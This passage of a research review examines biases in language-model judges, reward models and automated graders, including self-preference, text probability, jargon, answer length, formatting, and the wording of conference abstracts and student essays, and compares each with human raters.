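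Awuni and colleagues then estimated how much of the family preference remained after accounting for probability. Adding the judge's probabilities to a model that already controlled for answer length and each family's overall strength reduced the family coefficient by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. For a judge that would otherwise choose each answer half the time, these coefficients correspond to choosing an answer from its own family 57.4 percent and 52.9 percent of the time. Familiarity is therefore associated with more than half of the family preference, and some of the preference remains unexplained.

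A typical difference in text probability had a small effect on its own. An advantage of one standard deviation would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 percent to about 53.6 percent. The effect could be larger, because the judges reversed their choice in 55.4 percent of pairs when the answers switched places, and the researchers counted each reversal as a tie. It could also be smaller if probable answers were better in ways that the controls missed. The researchers say that resolving this would require changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

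Together, these experiments make it likely that judges favor text to which they assign a high probability, and do so more than people's preferences would justify. They don't support Wataoka and colleagues' stronger claim that this tendency is the essence of self-preference.

### Why hard wording can be easy for a model

A model judge's preference for probable text is harmful mainly when wording that is easy for models is not easy for people. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) argue that this mismatch is growing.

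Language models are trained on far more text than people read, and they retain more of it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model can therefore complete the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. Oh and Linzen expect models to have the same advantage with set phrases from many dialects and styles of writing. The advantage probably also applies to technical terms such as "lipolysis".

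Models also have near-perfect memory of the text in front of them. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat did the eating, because they have to keep three animals in mind at once. They slow down at "ate" far more than models' probabilities would predict. Readers also stumble over "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, while models show only mild difficulty. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model can track several readings of a sentence at once. A judge that relied on its own text probabilities would therefore penalize such sentences too little.

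Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well 17 language models from three families predict the time people take to read stories and newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and the predictions got steadily worse as model size increased. The models generally underestimated how long people spent reading nouns and adjectives, and larger models underestimated it by more. Oh and Schuler (2023) found in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* that predictions improve until a model has been trained on about two billion tokens of text, then get worse.

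Rare words account for much of this decline. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) sorted the words in four collections of texts into five groups by how common they are. The mismatch between large models and readers was greatest for the rarest fifth. They also examined one family of models at different stages of training. For about the first 1,000 training steps (roughly two billion tokens), learning to predict rare words brought the models closer to human readers. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting rare words but moved away from human readers, and the largest models moved furthest.

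These were general texts, and nobody asked the readers whether they liked them. The models also hadn't had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which can change the probabilities it assigns. Still, the results give good reason to expect that estimates based on a judge's probabilities will understate how hard a text is for readers, especially when it has rare words.

But a model can understate the difficulty of rare words without preferring them. A large model assigns "adipocyte" a higher probability than a small model does, but it may assign "fat cell" a higher probability still. A judge that favors probable text would then penalize the technical term, but less than people would. This fits the near-indifference to jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models, but it wouldn't lead judges to reward wording that people penalize.

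### When the complex wording is more probable

A judge that favors probable text will choose complex wording only where it is more probable. An example with invented probabilities shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, one of which is either "use" or "utilize", and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.25.

| Context | Probability of "use" | Probability of "utilize" | Perplexity with "use" | Perplexity with "utilize" |
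|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 0.20 | 0.02 | 4.09 | 5.15 |
| Engineering report | 0.10 | 0.12 | 4.38 | 4.30 |

In the everyday advice, "use" is ten times as probable as "utilize", and the complex version's perplexity is 10^(1/10), or 1.26, times as high. In the engineering report, "utilize" is slightly more probable, and the complex version's perplexity is about 2 percent lower. The example assumes the word doesn't change the probabilities of the other words in the sentence. In practice, one formal word makes others more probable, so a text that is formal throughout could have lower perplexity than one with a single "utilize".

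The 2 percent advantage would barely affect the choices of a judge like those in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. There, a drop of 0.183 in the family coefficient accompanied an average difference of 0.69 in the logarithm of perplexity. At that rate, the advantage would raise the chance of choosing the complex version from 50 percent to about 50.1 percent. This calculation is rough, but even an effect ten times as strong would raise the chance only to about 51 percent. The much larger difference in the everyday advice would lower the chance from 50 percent to about 48.5 percent. Familiarity could therefore produce a sizable preference for complex wording only if complex versions were much more probable than plain ones, or if judges were far more sensitive to probability than these were.

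Perplexity can also make technical wording look more familiar than it is, because models split long, rare words into several tokens. Suppose that "adipocyte" has four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the last three being almost certain once the word has begun. "Fat cell" has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, which makes it about six times as probable as "adipocyte". Yet if the same nine tokens surround each term, the sentence with "adipocyte" has a lower perplexity (3.77) than the one with "fat cell" (4.08), because the three predictable tokens lower the average surprisal. Oh and Schuler avoid this problem by adding up the surprisal of all the tokens in a word. Wataoka and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues use averages per token, so their measures could count a jargon-heavy answer as familiar because its words are long.

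No experiment described so far tests both whether complex wording raises a text's probability and whether that higher probability leads to a better verdict. The closest evidence on wording and probability comes from Oh and colleagues, who measured the probability models assign to rare words. However, they compared different words in running text rather than plain and complex versions of the same sentence, and their models didn't judge anything. Awuni and colleagues measured the link between probability and verdicts, but in answers that differed in many ways besides wording. *The Unreliable Judges* connects vocabulary to verdicts without measuring probability. It found that lexical diversity, or how varied a response's words are, correlated with the models' scores but not the experts', though varied words aren't necessarily rare or difficult.

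Researchers could test whether familiarity explains a judge's preference for jargon by using the jargon pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues have already shown to people. They would calculate each version's total and average probability under a judge with public weights, then separate the pairs in which the jargon version is more probable from those in which it is less probable. If the judge favored jargon only in the first group, familiarity would be a good explanation. If it favored jargon equally in both groups, it would more likely have learned to associate technical wording with quality.

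Judges have rewarded text as improbable as random variable names and literary nonsense, which gives some reason to expect the second outcome. But these are extreme cases, and a judge might still rely on familiarity when comparing two sensible answers.

Self-preference could also lead a judge to favor complex wording if its own prose is more complex than the alternatives, even if it never compares plain and complex synonyms. Current models produce some word sequences that are rare in human writing, and these may still be probable to the model that wrote them. But a judge that favored model-written text would not always choose the more complex version. It would have chosen the simpler summaries of scientific papers, which GPT-4 wrote, and the harder legal advice, which ChatGPT wrote.

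## Length bias and how to separate it from wording

Complex wording and length usually go together. In the pair of exercise answers, the jargon sentence is nearly twice as long, so a judge that picks it might be rewarding the technical terms, the extra words or the extra information. ChatGPT's legal advice used harder wording than the lawyers' advice but was about a quarter shorter, so a judge that favors long answers might well have chosen differently from one that favors complex wording.

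### Long words, many words and dense phrasing

The sentences below all concern the same fact about exercise.

| Version | Sentence | Words | Letters per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Exercise can lower your blood pressure. | 6 | 5.5 |
| Long words | Exercise ameliorates hypertension. | 3 | 10.3 |
| Many words | If you get some exercise, you may find that your blood pressure starts to go down. | 16 | 4.1 |
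| Dense phrasing | Exercise blood pressure gains are real. | 6 | 5.5 |

A judge that rewarded only length would choose the wordy version, even though it has the shortest words, and would put "ameliorates hypertension" last because that version is the shortest sentence, despite having the longest words. The dense version matches the plain one in sentence length and word length but is harder to read. The reader has to work out how four nouns fit together, and might even conclude that exercise raises blood pressure.

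### Why longer answers win

Longer answers often contain more information, which is a good reason to prefer them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that this accounts for most of the apparent preference for length. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer rises with the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

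Desirability covers the qualities that make an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with entropy, a measure of how varied a text is.

The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them. The researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and this version won less than half the time against the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers to a prompt asking for comprehensive coverage beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones.

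Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers within set word limits and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7 percent of the time. The win rate rose to 71.2 percent at 708 words, then fell to 67.0 percent at 913 words. Entropy was still rising at that point, so the researchers attribute the fall to lower desirability. But they have no separate measure of desirability, so this explanation is hard to check. Unusual words might also raise a text's entropy without adding facts, which would make a rewrite in jargon seem more informative than it is.

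They also had twenty-five people who worked in technology and knew about language models judge the same kinds of answers. When GPT-4 gave detailed answers instead of concise ones, its win rate rose by 50.8 percentage points among people and 49.9 points with the model judge. For Llama 3, both rose by about 40 points. For Qwen 1.5, the increase was 36.3 points among people and 29.5 with the judge. The judge therefore did not exaggerate people's preference for detailed answers, at least compared with these rather expert readers.

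### Removing length with a regression

A benchmark that rewards detail is easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the benchmark's baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, which raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 percent. Telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9 percent.

They corrected for this by predicting the judge's choices with a regression. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x,

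P(m preferred to b) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh((len_m − len_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. The first two terms, θ_m and θ_b, are the models' overall strengths. The middle term measures the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by s, the standard deviation of such differences, and the tanh function makes each additional word count for less. The coefficient φ is estimated separately for each model. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is (γ_x) and how much that difficulty affects each model (ψ).

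After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models are equally strong, φ is 0.6, and one model's answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.46, which gives that model a raw win rate of 61 percent. Without the length term, the win rate is 50 percent.

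With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9 percent with concise answers to 51.6 percent with detailed ones. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length-controlled win rate can still be far from what people choose. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-4's concise answers won 10.8 percent of the time with human readers and 16.0 percent with the model judge, but length control raised the judge's figure to 35.2 percent. Hu and colleagues consider this a failure of the method, but it is partly a consequence of what the regression estimates. Concise answers lose partly because they leave things out, and removing the effect of length also removes much of that penalty.

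The regression also needs both long and short answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this, so the estimate for a model that always writes at length can be wrong. Dubois and colleagues exploited a related weakness by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones intact. The regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7 percent before length control to 25.9 percent after it. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent.

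None of the terms measures wording. If a model's longer answers are also more technical, the length term absorbs part of the judge's response to technical language. The rest stays in θ, where it is mistaken for ability. A model could therefore rise in a length-controlled ranking by using fancier words in answers of the same length, if the judge rewards such words.

Hu and colleagues instead compared each answer with a baseline answer from the same 200-word length range. The judge's win rates then came within about one percentage point of people's. This method avoids guessing how a model would have done at another length, but two answers of equal length can still differ in content and wording.

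### What human votes show about length

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to people's votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). For each pair of answers, they calculated the relative difference in length, (A − B) / (A + B), and did the same for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. They added these differences to the regression that estimates each model's strength.

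Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent. When the researchers left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, which means that much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers containing them. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

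Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar pattern in users' votes on the company's chat application. Answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67 percent of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. Users also favored answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of more careful thought, or because the slower models were better.

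The same problem affects the figures for length, because stronger models may write longer answers. Liu (2026) analysed 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes and found that word count predicted the winner better than any of ten other style features, including average sentence length and a readability score. But the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the comparison was limited to models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Most of the apparent preference for length therefore seems to reflect which model wrote the answer.

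Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers a newer set of about 50,000 votes, cast by British and American adults through June 2026, and shows no preference for length. After controlling for model strength, an answer one standard deviation more verbose had a 49 percent chance of beating an otherwise similar one. An answer that did more to achieve the user's goal had a 56 percent chance. A language model scored the conversations' content, so "verbosity" may mean padding more than word count. Participants praised thorough answers and complained about "walls of text", sometimes when describing the same models.

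These results are consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, where people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. People seem to want more information, and they vote for long answers when those answers provide it.

### Length bias in newer judges

Model judges no longer all favor length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on about 2,400 pairs of answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. With this many pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so these results show no sign of length bias.

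A correlation of zero could still hide a small penalty for length. If longer answers are often more complete, an accurate judge should favor them slightly. The researchers also used a single set of instructions and turned off extended reasoning in models that have it. They warn against concluding that length bias is solved.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to separate length from completeness. For each of 50 pairs, a language model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its original length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28, so only the two highest scores are clearly different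 from zero. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40 percent of their length, each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time.

Some reward models now penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models would score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in a short version and 477 in a wordy one. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually scored it higher when it was wordy. Several newer models made more mistakes when the correct solution was wordy, sometimes scoring a shorter, wrong solution higher. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

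Fein and colleagues could reduce both errors without retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations for wordy solutions and for short ones, and took the difference as a direction, p, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from the activations h for each new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This narrowed the gap between wordy and short solutions without lowering accuracy. But the wordy solutions might also have used different vocabulary, so p may reflect more than length.

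A study of wording therefore can't assume that length helps the complex version, since it may help with one judge and hurt with another.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

With formatting, by contrast, judges often exaggerate a human preference instead of reversing it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared winning and losing answers in several collections. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6 percent of winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5 percent of losing ones. In a set judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8 and 16.8 percent. For lists, the ratio between the winning and losing percentages was almost the same in both sets.

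The two sets contained different answers, so these figures only suggest exaggeration. Zhang and colleagues also made 200 pairs of answers for each feature by removing the feature from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. No people judged these pairs, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time, the one with a list 75.8 percent and the one with emojis 86.8 percent.

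In the researchers' own figures, emojis appeared in 0.73 percent of the answers that won human votes and 0.62 percent of those that lost. This small difference is in the same direction as GPT-4's preference for emojis, which makes the researchers' conclusion that people don't share that preference less clear.

Soumik showed people and judges the same pairs, each presenting identical content in plain text and with formatting. Two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73 to 97 percent of pairs. With only two readers and 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be 50 percent, meaning no preference. The judges therefore either favored formatting more strongly than people do or rewarded it when people don't care. The results show no sign that people penalize the formatting that judges reward.

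If a rewrite adds bold terms or bullet points along with jargon, a language model judge could score it higher because of the formatting, even if the jargon itself has no effect on the score.

### What a study of wording must hold fixed

To attribute a judge's preference to wording, a study has to compare versions with the same facts, errors and formatting, and about the same length. Raters in *Style Over Substance* (2025) favored answers with factual errors over answers that were too short, so if a plain rewrite drops even one sentence, it may lose for that reason alone.

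The plain and complex versions of a sentence are hard to match in length because long words take up more space. In the table of sentences about exercise, "Exercise ameliorates hypertension" has half as many words as the plain version but almost as many letters. A complex version with as many words as the plain one will usually have more tokens, so matching the token counts usually leaves it with fewer words. A researcher can make one set of pairs with equal word counts and another with equal token counts, then check whether the result holds in both.

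Another solution is to vary length and wording separately. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt that could help, which tells a model to add redundant sentences without introducing new information or changing the style. A researcher could use it to produce four versions of each answer. Suppose a judge gave them these invented scores:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.0 | 7.0 |
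| Complex | 6.1 | 7.1 |

Complex wording adds 0.1 points and length adds 1.0. Researchers who compared only the short plain version with the long complex one would find a 1.1-point difference and might attribute all of it to complexity.

Several common designs have that flaw, including open-ended requests to "make this more technical" and comparisons of average scores for complex and plain answers by different authors. Controlling for length in a regression on such answers helps, but it doesn't account for all the differences in content. Length-controlled win rates have the same limitation, and because they compare whole models, they can't show which feature of the writing affected a judge's preference.

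Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon pairs are better than any of these designs, but the two versions could still differ in length. In the separate length test, the reward models mostly chose longer answers, while people mostly chose shorter ones. If the jargon versions were usually longer, the models might have chosen jargon less often had the lengths been equal, and some of people's apparent dislike of jargon may have been a dislike of extra words. Grouping the pairs by difference in length would show how much of each figure came from the jargon itself.

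## Scores from people and models on the same papers and essays

Tests that use matched pairs tend to be small because researchers have to write the pairs and pay people to judge them. Conferences and universities already have many human scores for real papers and essays, and a model can score the same texts. The human scorers know the subject, and in one case the scores span eight years. But the texts differ in much more than wording, so researchers use regressions to estimate how much weight each scorer gives to wording.

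### Reviews of machine learning papers

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Zheng analysed 32,638 papers submitted from 2018 to 2025, along with 124,615 human reviews and 81,850 machine reviews. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues generated the machine reviews for *Gen-Review* (2025) by uploading the papers to ChatPDF, a service that ran on GPT-4o. They generated them all between February and April 2025, so the same service reviewed papers from every year.

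Zheng measured long general words, long technical terms and variation in sentence length in each paper's abstract, then used a regression to estimate the weight of each feature in each year's scores, holding the other features and the abstract's length constant. In 2018, the weight of long general words in the human scores was +0.142, so a paper whose abstract was one standard deviation above average in such words tended to score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the weight was −0.015, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline was uneven, with a weight of +0.018 in 2020 and +0.080 in 2022. In the machine's scores, the weight was +0.080 in 2018 and +0.082 in 2025, and it stayed between +0.060 and +0.113 throughout.

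Combining several years gives steadier figures. The table shows the difference in score, in standard deviations, between an abstract at the 90th percentile of each feature and one at the median.

| Feature of the abstract | People, 2018–2020 | People, 2023–2025 | Machine, 2018–2020 | Machine, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long general words | +0.075 | +0.002 | +0.109 | +0.094 |
| Long technical terms | +0.071 | +0.002 | +0.015 | +0.019 |
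| Variation in sentence length | +0.045 | +0.052 | −0.020 | −0.001 |

In the early years, human reviewers and the model both rewarded long general words, and the difference between them could be chance. In the later years, the model still rewarded these words, but reviewers gave them almost no weight. The margin of error for reviewers runs from −0.016 to +0.020, which is narrow enough to rule out a sizable preference in either direction. Reviewers' overall scores therefore moved from favoring long words to neutrality, but not to penalizing them.

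### Why an unchanging reviewer helps

The human weight could have fallen because reviewers changed or because papers did. Abstracts certainly changed, since long general words became much more common in them, especially from 2024. A regression on human scores alone can't separate the two causes. Zheng's solution is to compare people with a reviewer whose standards can't have moved:

change in human weight = effect of changed papers + effect of changed reviewers

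change in machine weight = effect of changed papers.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the effect of changed reviewers. Between the early and later years, the human weight fell by 0.049 and the machine's by 0.008, so the method attributes a fall of about 0.041 to the reviewers. This works even if the machine is a poor reviewer, as long as its quality is consistent.

The method also works only if changes in the papers shift the human and machine weights by the same amount, because it subtracts one shift from the other. Zheng requires only that both weights move in the same direction, which is not enough. If changes in the papers had lowered the human weight by 0.05 and the machine weight by 0.01, the method would wrongly attribute a fall of 0.04 to the reviewers.

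Reviewers may only ever have cared about the quality of the research, and the better papers in 2018 may have happened to use more long words. If so, the human weight would be positive even though no reviewer liked long words. Once anyone could use a language model to add long words, those words would no longer be associated with good research, and the human weight would fall to zero without any change in reviewers' taste. The machine's weight would stay the same if the machine was responding to the words themselves and was poor at recognizing good research.

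There is some reason to think the model judged papers poorly. Demetrio and colleagues had it review each paper three times, once with a neutral prompt, once with a prompt requesting a positive review and once with a prompt requesting a negative review. With the neutral prompt, the model rated all but 35 of roughly 27,000 papers above the acceptance threshold, and its most common rating was "clear accept".

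The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. Zheng points out that the human weight was already close to zero in 2023, a year before the wording of abstracts changed sharply. But the weight had also been close to zero in 2020 and then recovered, so the 2023 figure alone is weak evidence.

Zheng says the machine reviews came from one prompt, so it is unclear how the three kinds of prompt were used. GPT-4o's standards were still constant, because every year's papers received the same three prompts. But two of those prompts specified the verdict, and a mixture of their ratings would be an odd measure of GPT-4o's own preferences. Its training data may also have included the older papers and their public reviews, in which case it had more information about the papers from 2018 than about those from 2025.

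The machine's narrow range of ratings also affects the size of the result. Zheng expresses each score relative to the spread of scores in that year, which makes people and the machine comparable but doesn't show how large the effect is in rating points. If the machine's ratings had a standard deviation of half a point, its reward of 0.094 would be about a twentieth of a point on a ten-point scale.

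### Random word lists and withdrawn findings

Relative to the machine's, the human weight on long general words changed by −0.0097 a year. To test whether the weight of every kind of word had declined, for example because reviewers' scores became noisier as the conference grew, Zheng ran the same analysis on 40 lists of random, moderately common words. The relative weight on these lists changed by an average of −0.0005 a year, and nine in ten lists fell between −0.0054 and +0.0051. None of the 40 changed as much as the long general words did, and shuffling the years 30 times never produced a change that large either.

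Zheng reports the probability of such a result by chance as zero, but 40 lists of random words can only show that it is below about one in 40. The lists are good evidence against a general decline. They can't rule out the possibility that long words stopped being associated with good research, because random words were never associated with it.

Zheng also lists seven findings that looked convincing at first but failed further checks. Numbers in an abstract seemed to raise its chances, but the search was matching names such as "GPT-4o". Penalties for promotional language and for words typical of language models disappeared once Zheng removed ordinary words from the word lists. An apparent reversal in what reviewers valued came from a single year. An apparent rise in the reward for varied sentence lengths was too small to distinguish from no change.

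Another of the seven looked like an inversion only in a simple analysis, where long general words seemed to lower human scores in recent years, with a weight of −0.030. With controls for the other features, the weight was +0.006, which is no clear effect.

The remaining withdrawn finding concerned the separate scores that reviewers have given since 2024 for a paper's presentation and soundness. Long general words seemed to raise the presentation score and lower the soundness score. The presentation gain disappeared when Zheng controlled for the number of authors, because larger teams use more of these words and also get better presentation scores. With the same control, the soundness penalty grew from −0.025 to −0.042 and passed both of Zheng's statistical tests. Technical terms were associated with slightly lower presentation scores.

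So reviewers may have started to hold long words against a paper in one respect. The main analysis doesn't control for the number of authors. If that control lowered the weight of long words in overall scores by as much as it did for soundness, the recent human weight would be about −0.015, while the machine's would probably still be positive. That would be a very weak inversion. The published analysis of overall scores supports only the claim that people ignore these words.

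Zheng measured wording only in abstracts, while the human reviewers and the model had the whole paper. Zheng chose abstracts because the full texts available in bulk came disproportionately from accepted papers. Authors also revise their abstracts after review, so for most years Zheng recovered the versions that reviewers had read, which made the decline in the human weight slightly steeper. The model, however, had read the revised papers. The study covers one conference, whose reviewers are unusually familiar with language models and may have become suspicious of elaborate prose sooner than most readers.

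### Whether judges preserve outdated tastes

Based on these results, Zheng warns that a judge trained or prompted to reproduce past human scores will keep rewarding what people valued when they gave those scores, even if people later change their minds, until someone retrains it. Zheng predicts that judges trained on older reviews will reward long general words more than judges trained on recent ones, and that authors who rewrite will gain more from the older-trained judges.

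Correlating a judge's scores with people's, the usual check, would miss an outdated preference in wording because wording has too little influence on the total score. In 2025 the abstract's features accounted for 0.2 percent of the variation in human scores and 1 percent of the variation in the machine's. The machine's scores still had a respectable correlation of 0.245 with people's, compared with agreement of around 0.34 between human reviewers in earlier research that Zheng cites. Finding an outdated preference requires estimating the weight of each feature, as Zheng did.

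The argument is plausible for reward models, which developers often train on a fixed set of labels and then use for a long time. It explains the scores from GPT-4o, ICLR's machine reviewer, less well. If GPT-4o's scores reflected the preferences of reviewers from 2018 to 2020, it should also have given higher scores for technical terms and varied sentence lengths, which those reviewers valued. It gave little or no weight to either. There is also no sign that anyone trained it to reproduce ICLR scores. It may have learned from its training text to associate long words with good writing, and the match with reviewers in 2018 may be a coincidence.

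Technical terms earned almost no reward, which fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models were roughly neutral about jargon. A judge may favor formal words like "utilize" without favoring technical terms like "adipocyte."

### Student essays

Essay graders, unlike conference reviewers, are often supposed to assess the writing. A language exam partly tests the range of a candidate's vocabulary, so rewarding rare words may be proper there. The question is whether models give such words more weight than human graders do.

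Some studies find close agreement between human and model scores. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) covers 27,683 essays from an official test of French as a foreign language. Human ratings correlated at 0.64 with the variety of an essay's words and at 0.60 with their length in syllables. Scores from models trained on those ratings correlated with both features about as strongly, which is expected because the models learn to reproduce human ratings. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) tested prompted models on graduate students' academic English and found that their scores for academic vocabulary were relatively close to those of human assessors. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that people, ChatGPT and Llama all tended to give slightly higher marks to essays that were harder to read.

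Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison with recent models in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had marked for students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same work out of 100. The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, combined them into six components, and estimated how many marks each component was worth on the 608 assignments set aside for testing. Only three components clearly mattered to either the staff's marks or the models' combined mark.

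| Component | Marks per unit, people | Marks per unit, models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Richness and variety of vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34 |

People and models both rewarded a rich vocabulary, but the models rewarded it more. The difference is larger than the table suggests because the models' marks varied less. Relative to the spread of each group's marks, vocabulary counted roughly two to three times as much for the models as for people.

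People may have ignored sentence complexity, or they may have rewarded it almost as much as the models did. The data are consistent with both, because the margin of error on the human figure runs from about −0.32 to +0.34, which just reaches the models' figure. Corsi and colleagues interpret sentence complexity as a feature that models reward and people ignore, which is how the figures look without the margin of error.

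The evidence is stronger that the models' marks depended more on the writing overall than people's did. The six components and the student's university explained 11.1 percent of the variation in human marks and 32.0 to 36.5 percent of the variation in each model's marks. Human marks are noisier, which lowers their figure, but even if only half of their variation were repeatable, these factors would explain just 22 percent of that half, still less than for any of the models. The gap varied by university. At Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, most features correlated more strongly with the models' marks than with people's, but at Nottingham fewer than half did.

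Studies of younger students have found similar results. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, presented in April 2026, compares the Qwen model with human raters on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. Qwen's overall scores were highly consistent with the human raters' scores, but it gave more weight to sophisticated words, complex sentences and correct grammar, especially in the best essays. Human raters forgave small errors and cared more about content and visual presentation. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compares five models with 37 German teachers. Corsi and colleagues cite it as evidence that models give more weight to language than to content.

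Some differences between model and human scores do not favor elaborate writing. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found that GPT and Llama models scored short essays higher than people did, and longer essays with minor errors lower. Penalizing errors more heavily may also partly explain why models appear to reward sophisticated language, since students with large vocabularies probably make fewer mistakes.

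Good students tend to use more sophisticated language, so a model that recognized good arguments more reliably than a tired marker would also seem to reward long words, even if it judged only the arguments. Scoring rewritten versions of the same answer avoids this problem.

### Rewriting answers at different reading levels

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) studies the scoring of a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about a dilemma, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and explain what they would do. A language model identifies relevant behavior in the answer, such as ways of resolving the conflict, and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The developers designed the system to disregard writing quality.

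Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite 545 answers at various reading levels while keeping the meaning. In one answer, "Kendra's focus on deadlines and Alex's concern about trust are both valid" became "Kendra cares about finish dates. Alex worries about trust. Both are right." The whole answer dropped from a twelfth-grade reading level to a second-grade one, and its score stayed at 4.6.

Average scores rose slightly and fairly steadily with reading level, from 2.89 for the simplest versions (third grade) to 3.11 for the original answers (tenth grade) and 3.22 for the hardest versions (thirteenth grade). Walsh and Ivan describe most of these differences as very small or negligible, but the hardest versions scored nearly 0.3 standard deviations higher than the simplest. Some of that gap may come from lost content, since the simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words compared with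 49 for the hardest.

Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and no people scored the rewritten answers. If human raters had also scored the simple versions lower, the small slope would not be a scoring error. Still, the result suggests that wording can have little effect on the scores of a model that checks for specific content. Giving a model a list of criteria may not be enough to limit the effect of wording. When Corsi and colleagues gave their models each university's full marking criteria, none became more accurate, and Gemini became less accurate.

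### Structured analyses and expert readers

Judges can also overrate a text because its organization makes it look deep. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (ICLR 2026) compares two ways of prompting a model to analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy. One used a single prompt, and the other used a series of steps that asked the model to expose hidden assumptions, notice what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

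Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 15.6 to 32.0 percent higher, and judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also preferred them. To check whether the scoring criteria caused this preference, the researchers removed the criteria and asked judges from two model families to choose an analysis. They picked the structured one 96.2 percent of the time.

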